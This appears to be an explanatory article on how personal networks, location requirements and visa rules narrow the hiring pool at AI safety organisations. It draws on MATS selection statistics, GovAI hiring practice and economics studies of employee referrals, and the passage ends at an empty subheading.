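# How referrals, location and visas limit who AI safety organisations can hire

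## What is the effective hiring pool in AI safety?

An AI safety organisation's effective hiring pool consists of the qualified people it would notice, could have where it needs them, and could lawfully employ in time. AI safety is research and policy work intended to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents across AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Many of these employers want to grow and report that they cannot find enough suitable people, yet they reject most applicants, including some who look qualified. Limits on the hiring pool may be part of the explanation. Employers often find candidates through people they already know, they often want staff in a particular city, and immigration law restricts whom they may employ there.

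### Shortage and surplus

METR, a US nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do without human help, had around 35 employees when its chief executive told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. It had raised substantial funding, and she said the problem was talent rather than money. It offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relayed the interview. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that expects to direct roughly $1 billion to AI work in 2026, also reports trouble hiring. A team lead there wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. That post was a job advert, so its writer had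 a reason to stress the need, but an employer gains little by leaving posts empty when it has the money to fill them.

*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who appeared ready to advance at once. The interviewers found most of the professionals through responses to their earlier article on the same subject, so the sample may include more frustrated applicants than satisfied ones. This would not affect the employers' counts.

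The two sides disagree about how many rejected applicants could have done the job, which application numbers don't show. One commenter under the Coefficient Giving post argued that an employer is not short of talent if it has even one qualified applicant but leaves a supposedly critical role open over "fit". Julian Hazell, who has hired grantmakers, wrote in the same discussion that many applicants are bright and care about impact but lack several of the traits the work demands. Some hiring teams told the interviewers that they had received CVs tailored too closely to the advert to be authentic, and that some applicants could not discuss the experience they had listed.

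The shortage also varies by type of worker. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor Barnes (2025) reported that the leaders of 38 organisations found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. One type of post can have hundreds of rejected applicants while another stays unfilled. Because European citizenship is a legal status, what employers describe as a lack of talent may include a lack of people with the right passport.

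### Who hires, and how

Most of the employers are small. McAleese's list of technical organisations has about 600 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations, an average of nine, and only six of the entries exceed 20. The employers include safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Among government bodies, McAleese lists the UK's AI Security Institute with 75 people across technical and governance work and the European AI Office with 50. University groups make up much of the rest. These figures are rough because McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the method misses people who work on safety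 at organisations without that label.

Employers and shared offices cluster in a few cities, or hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Many people first reach a hub through a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term research placement with a mentor. The best known is MATS, which ran its autumn 2026 programme mainly in Berkeley and London. The programme lasted ten weeks, with mentors from companies and nonprofits, and offered fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Companies also run their own fellowships, such as OpenAI's pilot safety fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Employers often use these programmes to find staff. Former fellows of Pivotal, a smaller programme with 129 alumni, have gone on to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits.

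An employer can hire through an open round, which it advertises and anyone may enter, or a closed round, which is limited to people it approaches itself and referrals, who are recommended by someone it knows. The later steps are similar in both. A member of staff reads each application, which takes from 30 seconds to about five minutes according to the accounts in *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*. Those who pass usually do a work test, which is a timed sample task, and then interviews. Some employers finish with a work trial, in which the candidate works with the team for days or weeks before any offer. According to METR's *Careers* page, its candidates can expect some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial, "subject to visa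 and other restrictions".

The hiring process can be long. One senior professional described to the interviewers an eight-stage process over eight months for a post managing a small team. Fellowship applications also take a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one application to MATS, including 13 on mentor-specific forms and three on a work test. The applicant also had to supply two references, and received no offer.

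MATS has published unusually detailed figures on how many applicants it rejects at each stage. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar, which left 1,991. A language model also scored applicants against fixed criteria, and these scores cut the field to 804. The remaining applicants then chose which mentors to apply to. The mentors' teams gave 519 of them a work test or interview and put 189 on a ranked list. MATS made offers to 126 and placed the other 63 on a waiting list. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* shows the acceptance rate falling from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

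### "Qualified" and "the best hire"

A person is qualified for a job if they could do it to the standard the employer needs. To be the best hire, they must also be better than everyone else the employer could take. An employer with one vacancy and 20 qualified candidates must reject 19 of them, even if it makes no mistakes. Similarly, mentors' teams thought all 63 people on the MATS waiting list were good enough to rank, but each missed out because someone else was ranked higher or there were too few places.

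Looking qualified on paper is even weaker evidence. The hiring manager who found 20 strong candidates a round was deciding who should go forward, before any test of their work. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

A wider search can lead to an extra hire if it finds a qualified person for a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the employer already has a qualified candidate, finding another changes the outcome only if the new person is better, and they then take the job in that candidate's place.

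### The three filters

The first filter is whether the employer notices a candidate. A closed round excludes everyone the employer doesn't know or hear about. An open round lets strangers apply, but a reader who spends 30 seconds on a stranger's CV may still overlook them, particularly if their experience is in a field the reader doesn't know.

The location filter excludes people who cannot work where the employer requires. Someone may have the legal right to work in California but be unable to move there because of children, a partner's job or the cost.

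The visa filter excludes anyone the employer cannot lawfully employ by the date it needs them. Timing matters as much as eligibility, because a permit that arrives after a ten-week placement has ended is useless to both the employer and the candidate. Applications for the autumn 2026 MATS cohort closed on 7 June and the programme began on 28 September, so selection and any immigration permission a successful applicant needed had to fit into sixteen weeks.

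The effective hiring pool for a job is the people who pass the referral, location and visa filters. It varies by job and over time, and the same organisation will have a larger pool for a remote job than for one in its office.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people worldwide are qualified for a certain kind of post. Employers know of 500 of them, 400 can work on site, and 600 could legally be employed in time. These numbers are invented to show how the filters combine.

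If the filters are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change a person's chance of passing another, the pool is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 120 people. If they overlap completely, the pool is 400, because the 400 people who can work on site are all among the 500 whom employers know, and those 500 are all among the 600 who are employable.

| Filter removed | Pool if the filters are independent | Pool if the groups are nested |
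|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 400 |
| Network | 240 | 400 |
| Location | 300 | 500 |
| Visa | 200 | 400 |

In both cases, 400 people face a visa barrier and could truthfully name it as a reason they cannot be hired. Removing it adds 80 people to the hiring pool in the first case but nobody in the second, because everyone there who lacks permission to work is also unknown to employers and unable to work on site. The number of people who face a barrier therefore does not show how many its removal would add. Removing a barrier adds only the people who face that barrier and neither of the other two, so a survey of applicants can measure the gain only if it covers all three barriers together.

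One filter can also hide the effect of another. In the nested case, removing the network filter alone adds nobody, but removing it once the location filter is gone increases the pool from 500 to 600. An employer that advertised an office job widely and found no new candidates it could hire might conclude that its network had missed nobody, when in fact the location rule had excluded the people its network missed.

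The referral, location and visa filters probably overlap a good deal, though not to the point of being perfectly nested. A person who spends ten weeks at a fellowship in Berkeley meets employers there, shows that they can live in a hub, and must have had permission to come. Someone who could not enter the country also misses those introductions. Hiring steps can also combine these filters. One interviewee pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days create problems with travel, visas and leave from a current job at the same stage.

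The example also shows roughly how much a small pool lowers the quality of hires. If the filters are unrelated to ability and the employer can rank candidates perfectly, a pool of 120 has only a 12% chance of including the best of the 1,000 people, but the best person in it will be, on average, about the eighth best of the 1,000. Doubling the pool to 240 improves that to about the fourth best. For a single post this may be a modest gain, depending on how much better the very best people are. If employers have 150 such posts to fill between them, a pool of 120 leaves at least 30 empty.

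That last calculation assumes that the posts exist and that somebody can manage the people in them. An employer with budget and supervisors for only ten people will hire ten whether the pool is 120 or 240. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that fellowships already have far more applicants than they can accept. The Coefficient Giving team lead wrote that generalist grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, heard that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others also limits hiring. He found, too, that internal headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from growing when they had the capacity to do so.

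## How much AI safety hiring runs through personal networks, and why?

Personal networks probably shape a large share of AI safety hiring, although the available estimates are guesses. Employers use their contacts to find people for jobs they never advertise and to check people who apply for the jobs they do, so even an open hiring round can depend heavily on what those contacts think of the applicants.

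### Estimates of closed hiring

gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that employers fill 30–50% of paid roles outside open rounds, and added that the exact figure is hard to know. gergo had talked to dozens of experienced professionals looking for AI safety work, but had not counted any hires. The guess also seems to cover the whole of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that overlaps heavily with AI safety.

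The 30–50% includes people hired in closed rounds, volunteers who joined the paid staff, and people who got a permanent job after a small contract. gergo also includes people who raise money for their own projects. No employer chooses these people, so closed rounds can account for only part of the total.

A commenter under the post agreed with the overall impression but thought it depended heavily on seniority. They guessed that over 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires. If the rates were exactly 80% and 20%, gergo's overall estimate of 30% to 50% would be right as long as between one sixth and half of hires were senior. Neither writer gives the actual share of senior hires, so their agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

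Counts from actual hiring rounds would be better evidence, but the published ones, such as the MATS figures for summer 2026, cover only people who applied to open rounds. They can't be used to measure hiring for unadvertised jobs. To measure that, an employer would have to record whether it advertised each job it filled and how it first heard of the person it hired. It would need both facts because someone hired through an open round may have applied only after a member of staff suggested it.

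Employers outside AI safety also rely on contacts. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported in its review of the 2025 tech job market that referrals seemed to be the only way to get interviews consistently. AI safety organisations may rely on referrals partly because they, like other employers, receive more applications than they can read properly.

### Why employers trust people they know

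Teichman's interviews for MATS suggest a reason more specific to AI safety: a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few junior staff before the quality of the mentoring drops, and more funding doesn't quickly change this. Employers therefore look for people who can work independently from the start, without much training.

Independence is hard to judge from a CV or an interview, but someone who has worked with the candidate for several months has had a chance to see it. The employers Teichman interviewed therefore gave most weight to direct collaboration or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They also worried more about hiring mistakes than an employer with plenty of managers would, because a researcher who needs more help than expected takes time from the same few supervisors.

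The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. Interviewees told Teichman that ordinary academic references are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". When a known AI safety researcher recommends someone, the employer can compare the recommendation with others from the same person. A candidate who worked for a researcher the employer knows may therefore have a much better chance than an equally able candidate who worked for a professor it has never heard of.

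AI tools may strengthen the preference for experienced people. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and create problems that someone else must fix. Organisations expected that they would need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, and the results support the idea that applications reveal little about later performance. This analysis, which is also the source of the summer 2026 admission figures, is unsigned and sits on a separate website from MATS's own. It is probably internal work, because the analyst had access to individual application records, made recommendations for the next cohort, and mentioned a labelling step done by someone with the same first name as the employee who runs the application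 process, according to MATS's staff page.

In three cohorts, the information in applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted which applicants would get in but had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave them. These results probably understate what applications can reveal, because mentors rated only people who had already passed selection. If almost everyone admitted has a high test score, the remaining differences in score cannot explain much of the variation in ratings.

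The interviews have several limits. Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions, and it does not say how many of the 23 interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, which may have favoured employers already connected to it, and it interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it runs a fellowship that supplies the kind of endorsement employers said they wanted. A reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, and was told that MATS had not expressly assessed this.

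It is also unclear how scarce supervisors are. MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. Some of those it rejected may have been poor supervisors or worked on topics it did not want to support. Still, more people seem to be willing to supervise than organisations trust to do it.

Scarce supervision explains why an employer would want a trusted opinion before hiring someone, but not why it would skip the advert, since it could advertise widely and ask for references later. gergo gives other reasons for skipping it. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, particularly when they include several interviews, paid work tests and trials lasting up to a week. Employers are reluctant to fire people, partly because funders may take a dismissal as a sign of bad management. Hiring managers for specialised jobs also tend to think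 they can find most of the eligible people through their networks. An employer that acts on this belief has little chance of finding out if it is wrong, because it never sees the people who would have answered an advert.

Employers may also prefer insiders because they want what gergo calls "context", meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations and culture. One highly skilled newcomer applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was rejected in the first round, and could not understand why. After going to an effective altruism conference, the newcomer told gergo they now understood. gergo expects context to matter more in management, fundraising and strategy than in operations, communications or empirical technical research. This fits the commenter's guess that senior hiring is more closed than junior hiring.

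Employers differ in how much context they want applicants to have. A hiring manager at a small AI governance group said applicants needed to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about it, but did not need to know the community's vocabulary, people or events. The manager, who believed that AI safety groups had hired too many insiders, had deliberately tried to recruit more widely.

### How employers find and check candidates

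Staff at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have explained how to search for candidates through contacts. The organisation had usually published an advert, publicised it a little and waited for applications. A team member urged colleagues to look for people actively instead, arguing that the best candidates probably would not apply.

The first step is to go through employees' networks and ask well-connected people for names, preferably on a call or over coffee, because people answering an email rarely stop to think. Asking who is best at a specific skill, such as choosing the important questions in risk modelling, gets better suggestions than asking who the best risk modelling researcher is. SaferAI staff can also ask for shortlists from MATS, the Anthropic fellowship, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and Successif, which advises experienced professionals moving into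 AI risk work.

Staff then record promising people in a database, even when no suitable job is open, and consider who should contact them first. A strong candidate may have several conversations with the hiring manager before formally entering the process. Staff ask those who decline to suggest others, and the writer found that many were willing to join a call to do so.

This method can reach people whom nobody at SaferAI has met. MATS finds its fellows through an open application, and Successif works with people who are new to the field. But SaferAI only hears of candidates who have already impressed one of these organisations. The advice includes no count of hires, so we can't tell how much better the method works than an advert. The advice also recommends setting aside time for the search, and cites a rule of thumb from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that founders should spend between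 a third and a half of their time on hiring. An organisation that avoids open rounds to save time may not save much if it searches this thoroughly.

Volunteering and short contracts can serve as a long work trial. The organisation sees how someone works and can offer them a job without comparing them with other applicants. gergo describes people getting small contracts through people they met at conferences, and recommends effective altruism conferences to job seekers because about half the attendees and content focus on AI safety. This route favours people who can travel to these events and can afford unpaid or irregular work.

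Informal reference checks bring personal contacts into the hiring process at a later stage. One hiring manager with over ten years' experience in effective altruism organisations likes to speak to a broad range of people about a candidate, ideally people who have worked with both the candidate and the manager. The manager then knows how good their judgement is and how readily they praise people, and so can better tell how good a reference really is. Some large companies, by contrast, will confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment.

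The same manager accepts references from people with a conflict of interest, such as a colleague in the applicant's laboratory, but gives them less weight. The people who know a candidate's work best often like the candidate or benefit from their success, so excluding them would lose useful information. Careful checks matter more in a small organisation, where one mediocre early employee can do much more damage than in a large company.

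Another person with hiring experience objected that informal checks can bias decisions, and had noticed them becoming more common. This person now turns down most requests for an opinion and usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent first. Candidates can't correct a mistaken account they don't know about. Informal checks also work only when the candidate and employer share an acquaintance, so a candidate without one may reach the final decision with less evidence in their favour, even after doing well in every earlier stage.

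### Fellowships as a route into the network

Fellowships can bring newcomers into the network, because a fellow's mentor can later recommend or hire them. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes plans to match 120 fellows with 100 mentors or with research groups at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. Many supervisors therefore work for organisations that might employ the fellows. Some fellows would then get an extension of at least six months.

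Employers disagree about how long they need to observe someone. Some told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials designed purely for assessment, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

Many former fellows stay in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement without a formal definition of AI safety work, and described it as only roughly right. His sample includes only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field may be less likely to list it, so the true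 figure could be lower. MATS also gives a figure of about 80% for its own alumni, in an advert for its summer 2026 programme.

In Clay's data, 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship, including 7% of MATS alumni and 20% of those from ERA, another research fellowship. Clay thought this looked inefficient, but a commenter replied that some people may need six months rather than three to change career. Only 12% of the alumni listed an earlier fellowship, which suggests that most came from outside the fellowship system. However, people may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

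Some people do AI safety research without being employed to do it. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems safe, and another 29% were doing such research independently, for a total of 78%. Among all alumni surveyed, the share could range from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing this work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

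In the same survey, 63% of responding alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the listed kinds of connection. Still, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations from the network. A fellowship evidently introduces most participants to people in the field, but some still need further introductions.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. MATS compiled results from 123 respondents, of whom 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analyst concluded that connections and credentials dominated, although skills were the most cited single benefit. Participation was voluntary, and the analyst warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

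Neither survey shows how many alumni would have found jobs without a fellowship. MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, and those it accepts probably already have better job prospects than most. Comparing people who received offers with those on the waiting list would be more informative, because both groups were good enough for mentors to rank.

Contacts also help people get into fellowships. MATS lists "credible references" among the things that distinguish its strongest candidates and advises applicants to connect with the AI safety community. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in the summer 2026 round, mentors' teams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with a referee from another industry were ranked least often, at 4.4%.

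These differences do not show that the references caused the rankings. Someone with a referee at an AI safety organisation has usually done some work in the field, which would help their application anyway. Some applicants also dropped out before submitting any references. Among those who reached the final stage of the main research track, having a referee from an AI safety organisation only weakly predicted who was ranked. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant chosen at random, a guess based only on this fact would identify the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in an earlier cohort, adding this fact to reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings.

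Of the 189 people ranked in summer 2026, 140 had no referee identified as working at an AI safety organisation. So an open fellowship round can bring in many people without an established contact in the field, even if those with contacts have better odds.

The choice of mentors depends on trust too. In one selection round, 12 advisers chosen for their experience in the AI safety community reviewed applications from potential MATS mentors. MATS called the arrangement a "chain of trust". The advisers vouch for the mentors, who choose the fellows and may later recommend them to employers. This gives newcomers an endorsement that employers recognise, but it also gives a fairly small group influence over which kinds of researchers and research are endorsed.

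### Large open rounds at GovAI

GovAI, a London-based organisation that researches AI policy and runs fellowships, shows that an employer can hire from a very large pool of applicants. *Hiring Specialist* (2025), its advert for someone to run its hiring rounds, describes the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications without missing anyone suitable. The advert does not specify the period these applications cover or whether all 30 candidates would be hired. If they were, the success rate would be 0.2%, far below the 5.7% of applicants who received offers from MATS in summer 2026.

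Reading 15,000 applications once would take between 125 and 1,250 hours at the speeds AI safety hiring staff have reported, which range from 30 seconds to five minutes per application. The upper figure is more than seven months of full-time work, and it excludes marking work tests. GovAI was recruiting a hiring manager at the same time as the specialist, whom it expected to pay £66,000 to £80,000 a year. An organisation with nine staff, the average among technical AI safety organisations, could hardly afford to do the same for every vacancy. Smaller employers could share the cost, or use a language model for early screening as MATS does.

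GovAI's open rounds still involve its contacts. The specialist's duties include headhunting, so some people may apply because GovAI has approached them. Applicants for the specialist post itself submitted a written application and then did a paid remote work test. GovAI checked references only at the interview stage, so people it didn't know could show their ability before it asked anyone about them.

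Work tests of this kind can also assess non-technical skills. 80,000 Hours tests prospective careers advisers for about two hours, mostly on a call discussing possible clients with a member of staff. Such tests take time to prepare and often suit only one role, which makes them a lot of work for an employer that hires one or two people a year. They are easier to justify when an organisation can use the same test for many applicants, as GovAI can.

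## Do referrals find better people, and whom do they miss?

Referred workers tend to stay longer than other hires, and in some jobs they also do better work. Economists have found this among lorry drivers, call-centre staff and online freelancers, but none of the main studies covers AI safety. Other studies have found that people making referrals often pass over capable candidates they know. Whether an AI safety employer gains by relying on referrals depends on how much more accurately it can judge referred candidates and how many other people it ignores as a result.

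### Referrals as information about hidden ability

The economic theory of referrals starts with Montgomery's *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (1991), which assumes that able workers tend to know other able workers. An employer can't see an applicant's ability before hiring, but it has watched its own staff work. It should therefore ask its most productive employees for referrals, because their contacts are more likely than strangers to be productive too. In the model, referred workers earn more, and employers expect less of applicants without a referral.

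Hensvik and Nordström Skans (2012), in *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, tested this idea on Swedish employment records that included ability test scores. They found that, in firms that hired former co-workers of their current staff, employees with higher scores were more likely to have worked with a new hire before. This fits the theory, but the same pattern could appear if able employees had more say in hiring.

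People also tend to know others of the same ethnicity, gender, age, income or religion, which sociologists call homophily. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) added this to a model of referrals in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*. In their model, each current worker recommends one person, usually from their own group, and the employer hires that person only if they look better than the average open applicant. When one group holds most of the jobs, some of its members receive several referrals while many people in the other group receive none. Employers then learn about fewer people, so they miss good workers even though the two groups are equally able.

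People without referrals also suffer from what economists call a lemons effect. Suppose 200 people want work and half of them are good at it. Employers receive referrals for 100, hire the 50 good ones and reject the other 50. The open pool then contains those 50 rejected people and the 100 whom nobody referred. Only a third of this pool is good at the work, compared with half of the people nobody referred. An employer that judges open applicants by the average of the pool will therefore underrate those without referrals. A good work test reduces this problem because the employer can judge each applicant separately.

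*Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2020) presents a model in which homophily creates disparities between groups that start with equal ability and equal employment, whereas most theories of this kind assume that one group starts ahead in employment. In the model, a group can fall behind just because it is small. By the same reasoning, people from professions with few members in AI safety, such as public health or human resources, would get few referrals even if every employee recommended their contacts in good faith.

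### Evidence from firms that hire through referrals

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks et al., 2015) used personnel data from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, though their skills on paper were similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as their non-referred colleagues on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also much less likely to quit, and earned slightly more.

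The patents are the closest measure of research output in these studies, but patenting is still quite different from AI safety research, where employers want people who can choose an important question and work on it without much supervision. The data also cover only people these firms hired or considered, so they don't measure the ability of people who never applied because nobody told them about the job.

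Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran experiments on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers now called Upwork, to find out why referred workers do better. They invited a random set of jobseekers to apply for administrative work and asked those they hired to refer other freelancers. They then hired the referred people and a random sample of applicants without referrals. The total sample was 1,266 people, according to *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

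Referred workers might do well only because they don't want to embarrass the person who recommended them. To test this, the researchers sent some referrers a daily report on their referral's work and implied that the referrer's own promotion depended on it. They told the other referrers that promotion would depend only on the referrer's own merit. This made no detectable difference to how well the referred workers did.

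The researchers then offered everyone a different job under another firm's name, without contacting the referrers. The job, which 173 referred and 92 non-referred workers accepted, was to visit three Twitter feeds every day and answer questions about them. Referred workers did better here too, although nobody had recommended them to this firm. Over the whole experiment, they were about 11 percentage points more likely than non-referred workers with similar CVs to submit their work on time, and 20 points more likely to continue with the job. The gap grew as the work went on.

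So the referrals contained information that the CVs did not. The most useful ones came from people who performed well and had strong ties to the person they referred. This supports the AI safety employers who told Teichman that they trust a known colleague's endorsement more than a standard academic reference.

In the last experiment, Pallais and Sands hired 282 new referrers, the 282 people they referred and 94 non-referred workers to write slogans in pairs. Each person changed partners over three rounds. Referred workers did much better with their own referrer than with somebody else's. Some of the benefit of a referral may come from two people already knowing how to work together. That would help a research team hiring a former collaborator, but not an employer acting on a tip from another organisation.

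Checking Twitter feeds every day takes diligence but little judgement, so these results may not carry over to research. The comparison was also with CVs, and an AI safety employer that uses work tests already knows more about a stranger than a CV shows, so a referral may add less.

A newer experiment suggests that referral schemes can help for a different reason. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) tested schemes in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. Staff turnover fell by 15%, even though the number of referrals rose only modestly. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the effect came from non-referred workers, who stayed longer in stores with a scheme than in those without. The best-supported explanation was that staff liked being involved in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. A research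 nonprofit with nine staff probably involves most of them in hiring already, so it may gain less of this benefit from a referral scheme.

The type of contact matters too. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes* (2021) separates referrals by family and friends from those by business contacts, and reports that people who struggle to get offers in other ways rely on family and friends. AI safety employers mostly want the opinion of someone who has worked with the candidate, and that person is closer to a business contact. A recommendation from a friend who has only met the candidate at conferences may be much less useful.

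Hoffman's (2017) review of this research, *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, weighs the possible benefits, such as lower turnover and lower recruiting costs, against higher wages, nepotism and harm to under-represented minorities. That harm is hard to measure from a firm's own records, because they rarely include the people staff could have recommended but didn't.

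### Whom people choose to refer

In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2015) observed whom job applicants chose to refer. They worked with the Malawi office of Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that was hiring people to carry out surveys. The office advertised with flyers, and 38% of respondents were women. After the applicants took a half-day of tests, the researchers asked each of them to refer a friend or relative. They randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either sex.

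When applicants could refer either a man or a woman, only 30% of the people they referred were women. Women referred a woman 43% of the time, while men did so 23% of the time. The men could have referred more women, because men who had to refer a woman were just as likely to bring someone as men who had to refer a man, and the women they brought were just as likely to qualify for the shortlist.

The researchers also varied the payment, giving some applicants a fixed fee for a referral and others a smaller fee plus a bonus if the person qualified. The smaller fee and the bonus together were worth about a day's wage. The bonus did not lead men who could refer anyone to choose more women or better candidates, but it did raise the quality of referrals from men who had to refer other men. Under the bonus, 62% of referrals qualified when men could refer only men, compared with 44% when they could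 refer only women. Beaman and colleagues suggested that the men might know less about the ability of the women in their networks, and warned that larger bonuses could increase the bias towards men.

Asking women for referrals did not solve the problem. The people women referred were about 13 percentage points less likely to qualify than the people men referred. Women made up 35% of qualified applicants from the flyers but 28% of qualified referrals, though that difference was not statistically significant.

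This was one recruitment drive for short-term survey work, and applicants, not employees, made the referrals. Some may have hesitated to recommend a strong rival for the same job, although the researchers found no sign of this when they made the competition more obvious. The gender figures don't measure how many women AI safety employers miss. The more general finding is that people know good candidates beyond those they name first, and that a more specific request can bring out others. An AI safety employer that asks its staff for "someone good" might get different names if it asked for someone good who has never worked in the field.

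### How accuracy trades off against the size of the pool

An invented example shows when a small pool of referrals beats a large open round. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same average and spread among referred candidates and open applicants. The employer scores each candidate and hires the highest scorer. Let *r* be the correlation between these scores and true ability, where 0 means the employer is guessing and 1 means it judges perfectly.

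The top scorer is usually both able and lucky. On average, only a fraction *r* of their lead over the average candidate reflects real ability. The expected ability of the person hired is therefore

*r* × (the expected highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution),

where *n* is the number of candidates. The expected highest draw is 1.87 standard deviations above average for 20 candidates and 3.04 for 500.

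| Search | Candidates | Accuracy *r* | Expected ability of the person hired, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 20 | 0.7 | 1.31 |
| Open round | 500 | 0.4 | 1.21 |
| Open round | 500 | 0.5 | 1.52 |

The two methods do equally well when the employer's accuracy in the open round is about 0.43. The open round has 25 times as many candidates, but this raises the expected highest draw by only about 63%, so an employer can do better with a fairly small pool if it knows the people in it well.

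In three MATS cohorts, applications explained shares of the variation in mentors' ratings that correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The first is too low for an open round to match referrals with an assumed accuracy of 0.7, while the other two are high enough. These figures are only a rough guide to an open round's accuracy, because they cover only admitted fellows and mentors can misjudge ability. No comparable figure exists for referrals in AI safety. If their accuracy were 0.5 instead of 0.7, an open round would need an accuracy of only about 0.31 to match them.

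The result also depends on how many people the employer needs. If it hires the top five from each pool, their average expected ability is 0.85 with referrals at *r* = 0.7 and about 1.05 with the open round at *r* = 0.4. The open round now gives better hires despite being less accurate, because the employer has to go much further down its list of 20 than its list of 500. A network that works well for a single vacancy may therefore work badly for an organisation or field that is trying to grow quickly.

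#### The cost of screening

At the reading speeds AI safety employers have reported, 500 applications would take between 4 and 42 hours to read once. But the employer doesn't have to examine them all closely. Suppose it chooses 25 people using a quick read with an accuracy of 0.3, then gives them a work test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with ability among those 25. The expected ability of the person hired is then about 1.56, and the work test would need an accuracy of only about 0.36 to match the 20 referrals. If each test took an hour to mark, reading and marking would take between 29 and 67 hours of staff time, before any interviews.

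Compared with the referrals, the employer gains about a quarter of a standard deviation. That could easily justify a week or two of work when hiring a research lead who will stay for years, but perhaps not when hiring for a three-month contract. A small organisation must also consider whose time it is using, since the people best able to judge a researcher are often the senior staff who are too busy to supervise one.

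Applying also takes up applicants' time. The people who interviewed the 18 career changers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours are spent by people who don't get it. Employers can avoid most of this by keeping the first stage short and giving the long work test only to a shortlist.

#### When the pools are not equal

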